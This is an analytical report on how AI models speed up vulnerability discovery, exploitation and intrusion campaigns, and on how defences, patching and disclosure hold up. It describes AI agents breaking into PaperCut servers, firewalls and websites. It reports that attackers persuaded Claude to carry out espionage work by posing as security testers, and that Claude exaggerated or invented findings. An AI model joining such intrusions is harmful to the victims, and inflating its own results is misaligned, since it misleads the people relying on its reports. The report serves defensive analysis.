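The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploit. If Grimes is right that attackers exploit under 2% of known flaws, an average of 20 hours would not mean that a typical new flaw becomes dangerous within a day. Before disclosure, though, nobody knows which flaws attackers will exploit.

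Exploitation in recent years also looks faster than it is because late exploits have not happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit half of the flaws they use after one day and the other half after two years. After two years, the average time to exploitation is about a year ((1 + 730) ÷ 2 = 365.5 days). Six months after disclosure, only the fast half has appeared, so the average is one day. The measured average could therefore fall from a year for flaws disclosed in 2021 to a day for flaws disclosed in 2026, even if attackers had not sped up.

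Missing late exploits cannot explain the whole trend. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the Clock's median fell from 771 days for 2018 to 84 days for 2021. Exploits for 2021 flaws have had about five years to appear in the data, so missing ones probably account for little of that drop. Much of the drop also came before capable language models were widely available, so AI is unlikely to be the cause.

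The Clock draws on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits from several sources, including CISA's catalogue and XDB, a database of exploit code. Published code shows that an exploit exists, but not that anyone has attacked a real system with it. The first recorded attack may come well after the first actual one, because investigators can only date the attacks they find. Because the Clock mixes records of published code with records of attacks, it is unclear what its average measures.

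A more useful statistic for setting deadlines would include only flaws that had a patch before anyone exploited them, and would follow each year's flaws for the same length of time. It would also show how many of those flaws attackers had exploited by days 1, 3 and 14, since an average hides the early attacks that a deadline is meant to prevent. Flaws exploited before a patch exists need separate figures, because faster patching cannot prevent those first attacks.

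## Flaws exploited before a patch is available

Patching gives no protection against a zero-day, but an attacker who has one can still fail. The attacker may be unable to reach the vulnerable program, other protections may limit what the flaw lets them do, and defenders may notice the intrusion at a later step in the attack.

### What protects an unpatched system

An outsider can exploit a flaw only by getting data to the vulnerable code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a security news column, describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a remote attacker take over some servers without logging in. The demonstrated attack worked only on servers that accepted a particular type of network connection, and Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million such servers on the public internet. Owners waiting for a patch could turn off that type of connection. Red Hat and AlmaLinux, which distribute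 versions of Linux, also published firewall rules to block the rarely used kind of packet the attack depended on.

Defenders can write a filter this specific only after someone has described the attack. If only the attacker knows about a flaw, a company has to rely on general rules, such as blocking every connection it doesn't need.

Requiring a login does not always stop attackers without credentials from exploiting a flaw. In November 2026 the research firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs. According to Hackaday, several widely used components passed incoming data to the vulnerable code before checking credentials.

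Many serious flaws are memory errors, like the overlong name example in the previous section. One protection against them, address randomisation, puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite part of memory doesn't know what is stored there. Another stops a program from running anything stored in memory it can write to, so attackers can't simply insert their own code and run it.

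A sandbox, such as the restricted process around a browser's JavaScript engine, limits what a program can do even after an attacker takes control of the program. But sandboxes are also software and have flaws. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two such flaws in Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code.

Developers can prevent most memory errors by using a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, which automatically blocks invalid uses of memory. Some code has to bypass these safeguards, for example to control hardware, and a mistake in that code can still cause memory errors. Java4Shell arose because Java replaces some common operations with hand-tuned machine code to make them faster. Memory safety also does not prevent logic errors, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password.

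### Why one flaw is rarely enough

A malicious web page has to get past several protections to take over a computer. It might need four flaws:

1. A flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine lets the page read memory it should not see, which defeats address randomisation.
2. Another flaw in the engine lets the page overwrite memory and take control of the engine.
3. A flaw in the sandbox lets the attacker out of the restricted process.
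4. A flaw in the operating system's kernel gives the attacker full control of the computer.

Fixing any one of these flaws breaks the chain, unless the attacker has a spare. If an attacker has the same independent chance p of finding and exploiting a suitable flaw for each link, then:

P(complete chain) = p^4

An attacker with a 30% chance at each link completes a four-link chain 0.8% of the time, and one with a 90% chance completes it 66% of the time. Tripling the chance at every link makes the attack 81 times as likely to succeed. Long chains protect well against attackers who struggle with each link, but much less against a model that is good at all of them.

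Spare flaws for the last step of an attack may already be cheap to find. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, and Hackaday reports that the model produced 948 working exploits that turn limited access into full control, at about $1,300 each. Attackers can also use less severe flaws to fill in missing steps. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Rocky Giglio of the firm Cloud Security Pros warns that companies that fix only their most severe flaws leave a backlog of lesser ones for attackers to chain together.

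### What Mythos Preview found and exploited

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for zero-days. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model with about a paragraph of instructions to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, and began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. The model could run the program to test its ideas. A final copy of the model discarded reports of trivial bugs.

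By April the researchers had thousands of findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. The oldest flaw they describe was 27 years old and let a remote attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both measured only whether a model could exploit known, patched flaws. ExploitBench used flaws in V8, Chrome’s JavaScript engine. The table combines the April and May results.

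| Target | Result for Mythos Preview | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 working exploits, against 2 for the older Opus 4.6 | No browser sandbox |
| FreeBSD file server | Full control from the internet without a login | Address randomisation absent, and a check for overflows did not cover this code |
| Linux kernel, remote attack | Flaws found, but no working exploit | Present |
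| Linux kernel, attack from an ordinary account | Nearly a dozen exploits, each chaining two to four flaws | Present |
| 41 known V8 flaws (ExploitBench) | Control of the engine with 21 of them | V8's internal sandbox present, the browser's own sandbox not tested |
| 898 known flaws (ExploitGym) | 157 exploited as intended within two hours | Optional protections switched off |

The 72.4% success rate that CSIS reports for Mythos probably comes from the Firefox test, since it would match 181 successes in 250 attempts. If so, it measures how often the model took control of an engine running outside the browser's sandbox, using flaws that Mozilla had already patched, and not how often it could take over a computer through Firefox.

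Mythos Preview got past complete sets of protections in other cases. Carlini and colleagues report that it chained four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. With the researchers' help, it also produced a web page that could write directly to the kernel of a visitor's computer. The researchers withheld the details because no patches existed, so outsiders could not check these claims at the time.

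Carlini and colleagues attributed the failure of remote attacks on Linux to the kernel's layered protections, but by early November Claude had written a working demonstration for the remote Linux flaw described above.

The researchers suggest that protections that work mainly by making exploitation tedious will weaken, because a model can easily repeat tedious work. They expect protections that impose a hard barrier, such as address randomisation, to stay useful. However, an attacker can get past a hard barrier by using another flaw, so these protections will also weaken if models make additional flaws easier to find.

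Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but offers no comparison to support this. It also criticises Anthropic for withholding details, which is a stronger objection because it applies whichever model is best. Anthropic has published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports. Readers can check a report against its fingerprint once Anthropic releases it, but until then they cannot tell whether the flaw is real.

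### First use for defenders

In April, Anthropic gave companies and developers responsible for important software early access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

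Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals of reports and patches. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
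| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of the unpatched reports are not real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review.

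The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had much worse results with unreviewed reports from a service that Anthropic launched in October for projects that opt in. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers found that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

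Maintainers and security firms also disagree about severity. In April, reviewers working for Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers know better how people use their programs, but they may also have an interest in playing down the flaws.

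*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's lower figure of 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That figure is probably too low, because the ledger gives details of a flaw only after a waiting period, and VulnCheck found 442 entries in the public register of flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. Comparing 217 with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because most of those findings never reached a maintainer.

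### Where the repairs wait

A flaw that a model finds in an open-source program usually passes through five stages before users are safe:

1. The model reports a possible flaw.
2. A security firm reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report.
3. Anthropic sends the report privately to the maintainers. It normally keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.
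4. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix.
5. They release the fix, distributors add it to their own versions of the software, and users install it.

Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings by November. Anthropic can avoid the wait by sending reports directly to maintainers, but they then have to check the findings as well as fix the flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

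Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. At that pace, a maintainer who received 20 reports at once and handled them one at a time would fix about six before the 90-day secrecy period ended, leaving about 14 unpatched. The real average is probably longer, because only the flaws that maintainers fixed quickly had patches by May.

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 open reports, even if no more arrived. The estimate is rough because some reports are invalid and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

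Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 fixes in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday. Their paid engineers know the software and can write and test fixes without first having to persuade someone outside the company that a flaw exists.

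Users may also have to wait for a fix after developers release it. The Linux kernel's developers fixed the remote flaw in mid-October, but Red Hat and Ubuntu, another Linux distributor, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. Attackers could study the published fix before these distributors' customers had an official update to install.

### When a flaw does not stay secret

The private period before disclosure, called an embargo, protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, used AI agents to find such a flaw from a rumour that told him only roughly what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that he could have exploited it well before the public patch. This is one case, and Madhavapeddy is an experienced programmer, so it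 does not show how often a rumour would be enough for someone else.

The cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search suggests why a hint helps so much. About 1,000 runs cost nearly $20,000, but the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A rumour provides some of that knowledge, and if it narrowed the search to 20 runs, the cost would fall to about $400.

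Attackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, while the flaws were still under embargo. CJ Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that one of the company's decoy systems recorded an attempt on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaws were publicly disclosed. The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service.

Details of PHP2Shell had leaked, according to Hackaday, and PHP's developers had to rush out their release. The attempt on the decoy doesn't show whether the attacker used the leak, found the flaws independently or had help from AI. It also doesn't show that anyone broke into a real website before the fix. Attacks during an embargo have happened before. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how the same decoy network caught attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before its disclosure.

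Java4Shell leaked a month after PHP2Shell. Calif disclosed it early, on 17 November, and Java's developers released fixes that afternoon.

Even without a leak, someone else may find the same flaw. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say that other researchers have independently found several flaws that AI tools had already identified. The developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

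If an outsider has a 1% chance each day of discovering a secret flaw, the flaw has an 87% chance of staying secret for 14 days (0.99^14) but only a 40% chance of staying secret for 90 days (0.99^90). As models improve, the daily chance of discovery rises, so short embargoes become more valuable. But overloaded maintainers are asking for more time, and disclosing a flaw before they have fixed it would help attackers.

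### Can repair catch up with discovery?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software large amounts of random data. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now use them routinely to protect important software. Developers can also run a model on new code before releasing it, when attackers have not yet seen it.

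The opposing expectation is that discovery will keep outpacing repair. Models can search more code each year for the same money, but volunteers don't gain hours in the day. AI could help write and test fixes, though a maintainer still has to trust the result. Discovery also doesn't remove a flaw by itself:

Change in the number of flaws = flaws introduced − flaws removed

Researchers could test whether the number of flaws in a program is falling by searching each new version with the same model and the same budget. Fewer findings would suggest fewer flaws. The model has to stay the same because a better one might find more flaws even in cleaner code. Developers would also need to measure how many flaws each new version introduces, especially if AI makes it easier to write large amounts of code.

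The overlap between independent searches can show how many flaws remain. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is:

Total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one search finds 200 flaws and another finds 150. If they share 100, the estimated total is 300, and fixing all the flaws found would leave attackers with much less to find. If they share only 10, the estimate is 3,000, and attackers probably know different flaws from the ones defenders are fixing. Similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, so the real total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

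The published figures show some overlap. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. During the ten days OpenAI spent searching the Linux kernel, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind. Neither figure comes with the full lists needed for an estimate.

Researchers could measure repair speed in a similar way, by following all the valid flaws reported in a given month and recording what share have a fix after 90 days and how many affected machines have installed that fix. If the share with a fix rises as reports increase, repair is catching up. The current totals mix old and new reports, but they suggest that volunteer projects are falling behind.

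A count of attacks would show whether the backlog is causing harm. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring about those flaws, but it is little evidence about the ones attackers find for themselves. To assess those, investigators would need to count the zero-days attackers exploit each year and how many of them were already waiting in a maintainer's queue.

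## Where AI-run intrusion campaigns succeeded and stopped

Between 31 August and 2 September 2026, an attacker used AI agents to break into at least 440 print-management servers in 48 countries, but became domain administrator at only 12 of the victims. Two security companies studied the campaign, and one recovered the attacker's files, which record where many of the attempts stopped.

### From a patch to 440 servers

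The servers ran PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August its maker published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws, which together let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

GreyNoise, a company that records attacks through a network of internet sensors, reconstructed what this attacker did. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker opened an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the fix. The attacker used AI to compare the versions, write an exploit and test it on a small private network. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into the first real victim, in Australia, and had domain administrator rights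 there about two hours later.

The main campaign started the next morning. Hundreds of agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A company that hosts a model can close an abuser's account, but it cannot stop the abuser from running a copy on their own computer. GreyNoise's summary does not specify whether this attacker used a hosted model or their own copy.

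Installing the patch within three days, the shortest deadline in CISA's new directive, would have kept these agents out, but not attackers who had exploited the flaws before the patch existed. Patching within five days would often have been enough, because about half of the break-ins happened on 2 September.

GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber describe the human role differently. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files the attacker left on a publicly readable server, argues that the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. The files include notes that an AI assistant seems to have kept for its later sessions on what had worked, what had failed and what to try next. The notes mention a user who requested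 work and interrupted a long scan. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agents did most of the tasks and a person set the goals.

### What the attacker reached

GreyNoise counted how many servers the attacker had taken to each stage when it last observed the campaign.

| Stage | Servers | Share of those entered | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 440 | 100% | An unpatched server that outsiders could reach |
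| Credentials copied | 280 | 64% | PaperCut's high default rights |
| System or domain secrets copied | 147 | 33% | The same rights, which open protected Windows data |
| Domain administrator | 12 | 2.7% | Powerful credentials on the server, an old unpatched flaw, or domain-wide rights for PaperCut itself |

On Windows, PaperCut runs with full system rights by default, like the support program on the open network described earlier. The PaperCut server usually belongs to the organisation's domain.

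The attacker became domain administrator in three ways. On some servers, the attacker reused privileged credentials held in memory. On some networks, the attacker exploited a pair of Windows flaws from 2021 that the organisation had never patched. In other cases, the organisation had installed PaperCut on the domain controller or given PaperCut's account domain administrator rights, so the attacker gave a new account the same rights. GreyNoise does not report how many takeovers used each route, but ordinary precautions would have blocked all three routes.

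Once the attacker acted, each takeover took between five and 144 minutes. At one American high school, the attacker went from entry to domain administrator in seven minutes. After each takeover, the attacker copied the whole organisation's credentials. GreyNoise could not tell whether the aim was ransomware, data theft or passing the access on to other criminals, so the eventual harm is unknown.

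The figure of 12 may be slightly too low. GreyNoise's timeline records a takeover at the first victim, in Australia, but its count by country shows none there.

At least one attack also stopped when the agents failed to get past a Cloudflare web filter, which inspects requests before they reach the target's server.

### Why 12 takeovers do not mean 428 defences held

The attacker did not follow up every break-in. At some victims, days passed between the break-in and the takeover, which GreyNoise attributes only to the attacker's inaction. The success rate depends on how many takeovers the attacker seriously attempted, a number nobody has published. The rate would be 2.7% if the attacker tried at all 440 servers and 30% if the attacker tried at only 40.

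The attacker seems to have taken over a larger share of the early victims, probably by putting more work into them. GreyNoise's timeline lists eight takeovers alongside the 78 organisations entered in the first hour. If all eight were among those 78, the attacker took over about one in ten of them, compared with roughly one in 90 of the remaining servers. The early victims are unlikely to have had much weaker networks than the later ones.

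Blackpoint Cyber's files contain better evidence of technical failures. One file from 1 September sorts 291 failed targets by cause:

| What happened | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack ran, but the server did not return the expected result | 161 |
| The agents could run code but could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server refused a change of settings that the attack needed | 56 |
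| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

Some of these servers may have had the patch, but the file does not distinguish them from servers with an unusual configuration or effective security software.

The 60 servers where the agents could run code provide the most relevant evidence about permissions. On 19 of them, Windows denied access when the agents tried to create the account. PaperCut's default rights would normally allow this, so the owners may have restricted the program, or security software may have intervened. At least 17 other servers could not reach the domain the agents expected, and seven did not run Windows. Least privilege could plausibly explain the 19 refusals, but not most of the 291 failures.

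The attacker's program could retry a target up to 100 times, so a failure on 1 September was not always final. When security software blocked the programs that copied credentials, later versions used another method that collected less data. A fix for servers that accepted only encrypted connections let the attacker finish work on eight more of them. A person could have made the same changes, but would have taken much longer to sort hundreds of failures and rewrite the code for each kind.

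The agents also broke the attacker's instruction to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and South Africa. GreyNoise's country counts include 20 victims in those 28 countries, and one of the 12 domain takeovers was in South Africa.

### An espionage operation with few confirmed successes

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means about five.

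The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from research to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

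Some of the group's difficulties came from the model, Claude, which often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which used up some of the time automation had saved. These were 2025 models, so current models may make such mistakes less often.

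Anthropic's report does not explain why most of the targets escaped. Their defences may have stopped the attacks, Claude's false reports may have wasted the group's effort, or Anthropic may have cut the group off in time by closing its accounts as it found them over ten days. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but had no comparable view of the victims' networks. The operation is therefore better evidence of how attackers divide work between people and AI than of which defences stop them.

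Some outsiders were sceptical of the report's larger claims. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a critic who thinks such AI tools probably reduce labour costs but do not fundamentally change how cyberattacks work.

### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

An attacker with modest skills got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Companies use these devices as firewalls and for remote access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in them. The attacker looked for management pages open to the internet and tried common passwords on devices that did not require multi-factor authentication.

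Requiring a second login factor or blocking outside access to the management pages would have stopped these password guesses. With neither in place, the attacker could copy the device's settings, which contained recoverable passwords for remote access and details of the network behind the firewall. At several organisations, the attacker used this information to get inside and copied the credentials of every account in the domain. In at least one case, the domain administrator's password was either stored on the firewall or easy to guess.

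The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs and plan attacks, and once gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it. The plans often failed on well-maintained networks. The attacker noted that targets were already patched, connections were closed, or exploits were for the wrong version of an operating system, and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The attacker could not repair a failed exploit or find another approach, and usually moved on to an easier target.

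AWS does not report how many organisations lost control of their domains, so there is no equivalent of PaperCut's 2.7%. The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several.

### Cheap attacks on company websites

A better-measured case comes from October 2026. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story about research by the security company NorForge, describes agents that tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. They succeeded at more than 100 companies, or roughly 8% of the sites if each company had one site. The attacker's instructions were shorter than 100 Chinese characters, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

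NorForge estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of AI services. That is about $4 for each site attempted, or about $50 for each success once failures are counted. At these prices, a campaign can be worthwhile even if most attempts fail.

Breaking into a website does not always yield valuable data, and Reuters could not establish how much the attacker took. The appliance company SharkNinja said the attacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. If so, the separation limited the damage, as network segmentation does.

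In an earlier case, an agent failed to break into any server. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who in May 2026 let the agent choose its own targets. The agent looked for servers running two widely used programs and found a few with vulnerable versions. Its exploit for the first program needed an automatic login or a public workflow, and the target had neither. Its exploit for the second needed an upload form that anyone could use, but the forms it found required a login.

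The same person, working without the agent, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Those attacks used different flaws, so they do not prove that the person was a better hacker than the agent. Unit 42 judged that the agent came close to succeeding, because it would have broken into servers with weaker settings.

### Are attackers short of exploits?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, argues that models like Mythos will not multiply attacks just by finding more flaws. Attackers use the easiest method that works. Most can already succeed with phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, so new exploits would not remove whatever is holding them back. He points out that convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes became almost free without causing the surge in attacks many people predicted. Using a new exploit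 against a real target takes more skill than using any of those tools, so he expects criminals to adopt it more slowly.

A reader of the essay replied that the flood did come, since losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. But the total covers many kinds of crime, and some of the rise came before capable chatbots were available. Losses from business email compromise, where better writing should help attackers most, barely rose. The totals are weak evidence against Saxe's argument, though they show that existing methods are profitable.

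The FortiGate campaign fits his argument well. The attacker got into 600 devices without an exploit, and when exploits failed deeper in a network, there were enough weaker targets elsewhere. Claude mainly saved the espionage group labour. It did write exploits for the group, but the group relied mostly on standard tools and, being state-sponsored, could probably have found exploits elsewhere.

The PaperCut attack fits Saxe's argument less well. The attacker searched for published exploit code on 31 August, then used AI to write a new exploit that gave access to hundreds of servers. By 9 September, a public security-testing toolkit included a ready-made PaperCut exploit, which the attacker used where the first was unreliable. The attacker could therefore have entered some of these servers without AI by waiting a few days, but more of them would have had the patch by then. The case suggests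 that a shortage of exploits can matter in the first days after a patch. It does not directly contradict Saxe, who includes known flaws among attackers' usual methods.

Saxe's argument is stronger for zero-days, which none of the three campaigns clearly depended on, but the evidence there may be changing. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is too short to establish a trend, and the count does not show how many of the exploits involved AI. Saxe's expectation of slow adoption will look less convincing if the total stays that high and investigators can link much of the rise to AI.

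### Faster versions of familiar attacks

CSIS argues that AI has mainly made existing methods faster, cheaper and easier to use. It cites a CrowdStrike count in which attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, mostly with familiar techniques. The three campaigns fit this pattern, since their attackers guessed passwords, exploited flaws and reused stolen credentials, all of which criminals did before language models. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft official, likewise said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that attackers still get in through easy, reliable flaws that have existed for years, then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale.

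Estimates of how much AI helps attackers vary widely. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* cites an investigator's estimate that AI made one group 30–50% faster. At 50% faster, a job that took three days takes two. Anthropic's figures imply a much larger saving in labour. If people do only 10–20% of the work on each operation, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, though checking false results would reduce that number. The difference may come mostly from how the attackers organised the work, since the seven-company group typed instructions and corrected failed commands, while the espionage group let Claude work for hours.

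CSIS's judgement that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" looks dated. CSIS based this partly on the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025–2026, in which one person used AI heavily but directed every stage. By October, agents given a few lines of instructions were spending most of a day breaking into a website. In November, Google described a system that compared patched and unpatched versions of web programs, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involvement, according to Help Net Security. The article does not give the system's success rate.

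CSIS also expects attackers with moderate skills and resources to gain the most, because they can recognise and correct a model's mistakes. The FBI emphasises a less skilled group, warning in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) that one freely available framework lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. The FortiGate attack partly supports both views. AI helped someone with limited skills enter hundreds of devices, but that person got stuck whenever a network differed from the plan. The PaperCut agents corrected many of their own failures six months later, so attackers may soon need less skill to get past such obstacles.

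### Which campaigns become known

Most of these campaigns became known through the attackers' mistakes.

| Campaign | Attempted | Entered | How investigators saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Not reported | Over 600 devices | Attacker's files on a public server |
| Unit 42's case, spring 2026 | Over 460 targets, by agent and by hand | 14 confirmed, all by hand | Files that the agent made public by accident |
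| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | Over 500 servers in one run | At least 440 servers | GreyNoise's sensors and the attacker's public files |
| Company websites, autumn 2026 | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | Control panels open to the internet |

In the website case, NorForge found more than 20 control panels that anyone could view. The company said the panels gave an "unusually detailed view" of the attackers' methods, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026). Google's evidence of the automatic exploit system also came from an exposed server.

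Attackers who leave files in public may be less skilled than those who don't, so the failures in these files could make defences look stronger than they would be against a careful attacker. But the files also record attempts that no victim would have noticed or reported, including all the agent's failures in Unit 42's case. They are therefore more useful than a list of confirmed breaches, if investigators check the entries. Blackpoint Cyber, for example, found that one of the PaperCut programs had counted some connections as successful before they had opened.

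Reports from victims and governments have a different bias, because a successful attack is more likely to attract an investigation. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country had confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded. That does not mean AI agents succeed 80% of the time. Let p be the real success rate, a the chance that a successful attack becomes known, and b the chance that a failed one does. Then:

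Share of known attacks that succeeded = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Suppose 4% of attacks succeed, and 10% of successful attacks become known but only 0.1% of failed ones do. About 81% of known attacks would then be successes, even though only 4% of all attacks succeeded.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, but describes these figures as a record of what people noticed and wrote up, not of everything that happened. Only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The increase could come from more attacks, more interest in AI or better detection. Google's analysts say that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", so investigators may also find AI-run attacks more easily than careful manual ones.

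Researchers could reduce these biases by starting with targets instead of known campaigns. They could choose 1,000 servers at random, then record when each owner installed a patch, whether anyone attacked the server and how far any intruder got. Sensors and decoy systems already record attacks that would have failed elsewhere. But a decoy has no real employees or administrators, so it cannot show how far an intruder would have got inside a working organisation.

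## What capability tests show about defended systems

Evaluators testing an AI agent can record its failures as completely as its successes, which investigators of real attacks can rarely do. But the evaluators also decide how well to defend the target. Until late 2026, most published tests used targets with few defences, so a high score mainly showed that a model could attack a poorly defended system.

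### Which limits each kind of test includes

The simplest test is an isolated challenge, such as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which evaluators plant the flaw. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

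Exploit-building tests, such as Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows patches, use real flaws but deliberately leave the target unpatched. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that the model has to work its way through, so they add other machines, accounts and permissions. In AISI's early ranges, the builders planted a route through the network, but its newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route.

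Other tests use systems built for real use. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' attack skills, covers current, publicly available software and hardware. Evaluators can also attack a working system with its owner's permission, as AISI did with a copy of its own cloud platform.

| Test | Patching | Permissions | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenges | Flaw planted | Mostly absent | Absent |
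| Exploit building | Target left unpatched | An ordinary account in the Windows test | Absent |
| AISI's early ranges | Flaws planted | Present, with a planted route | Absent |
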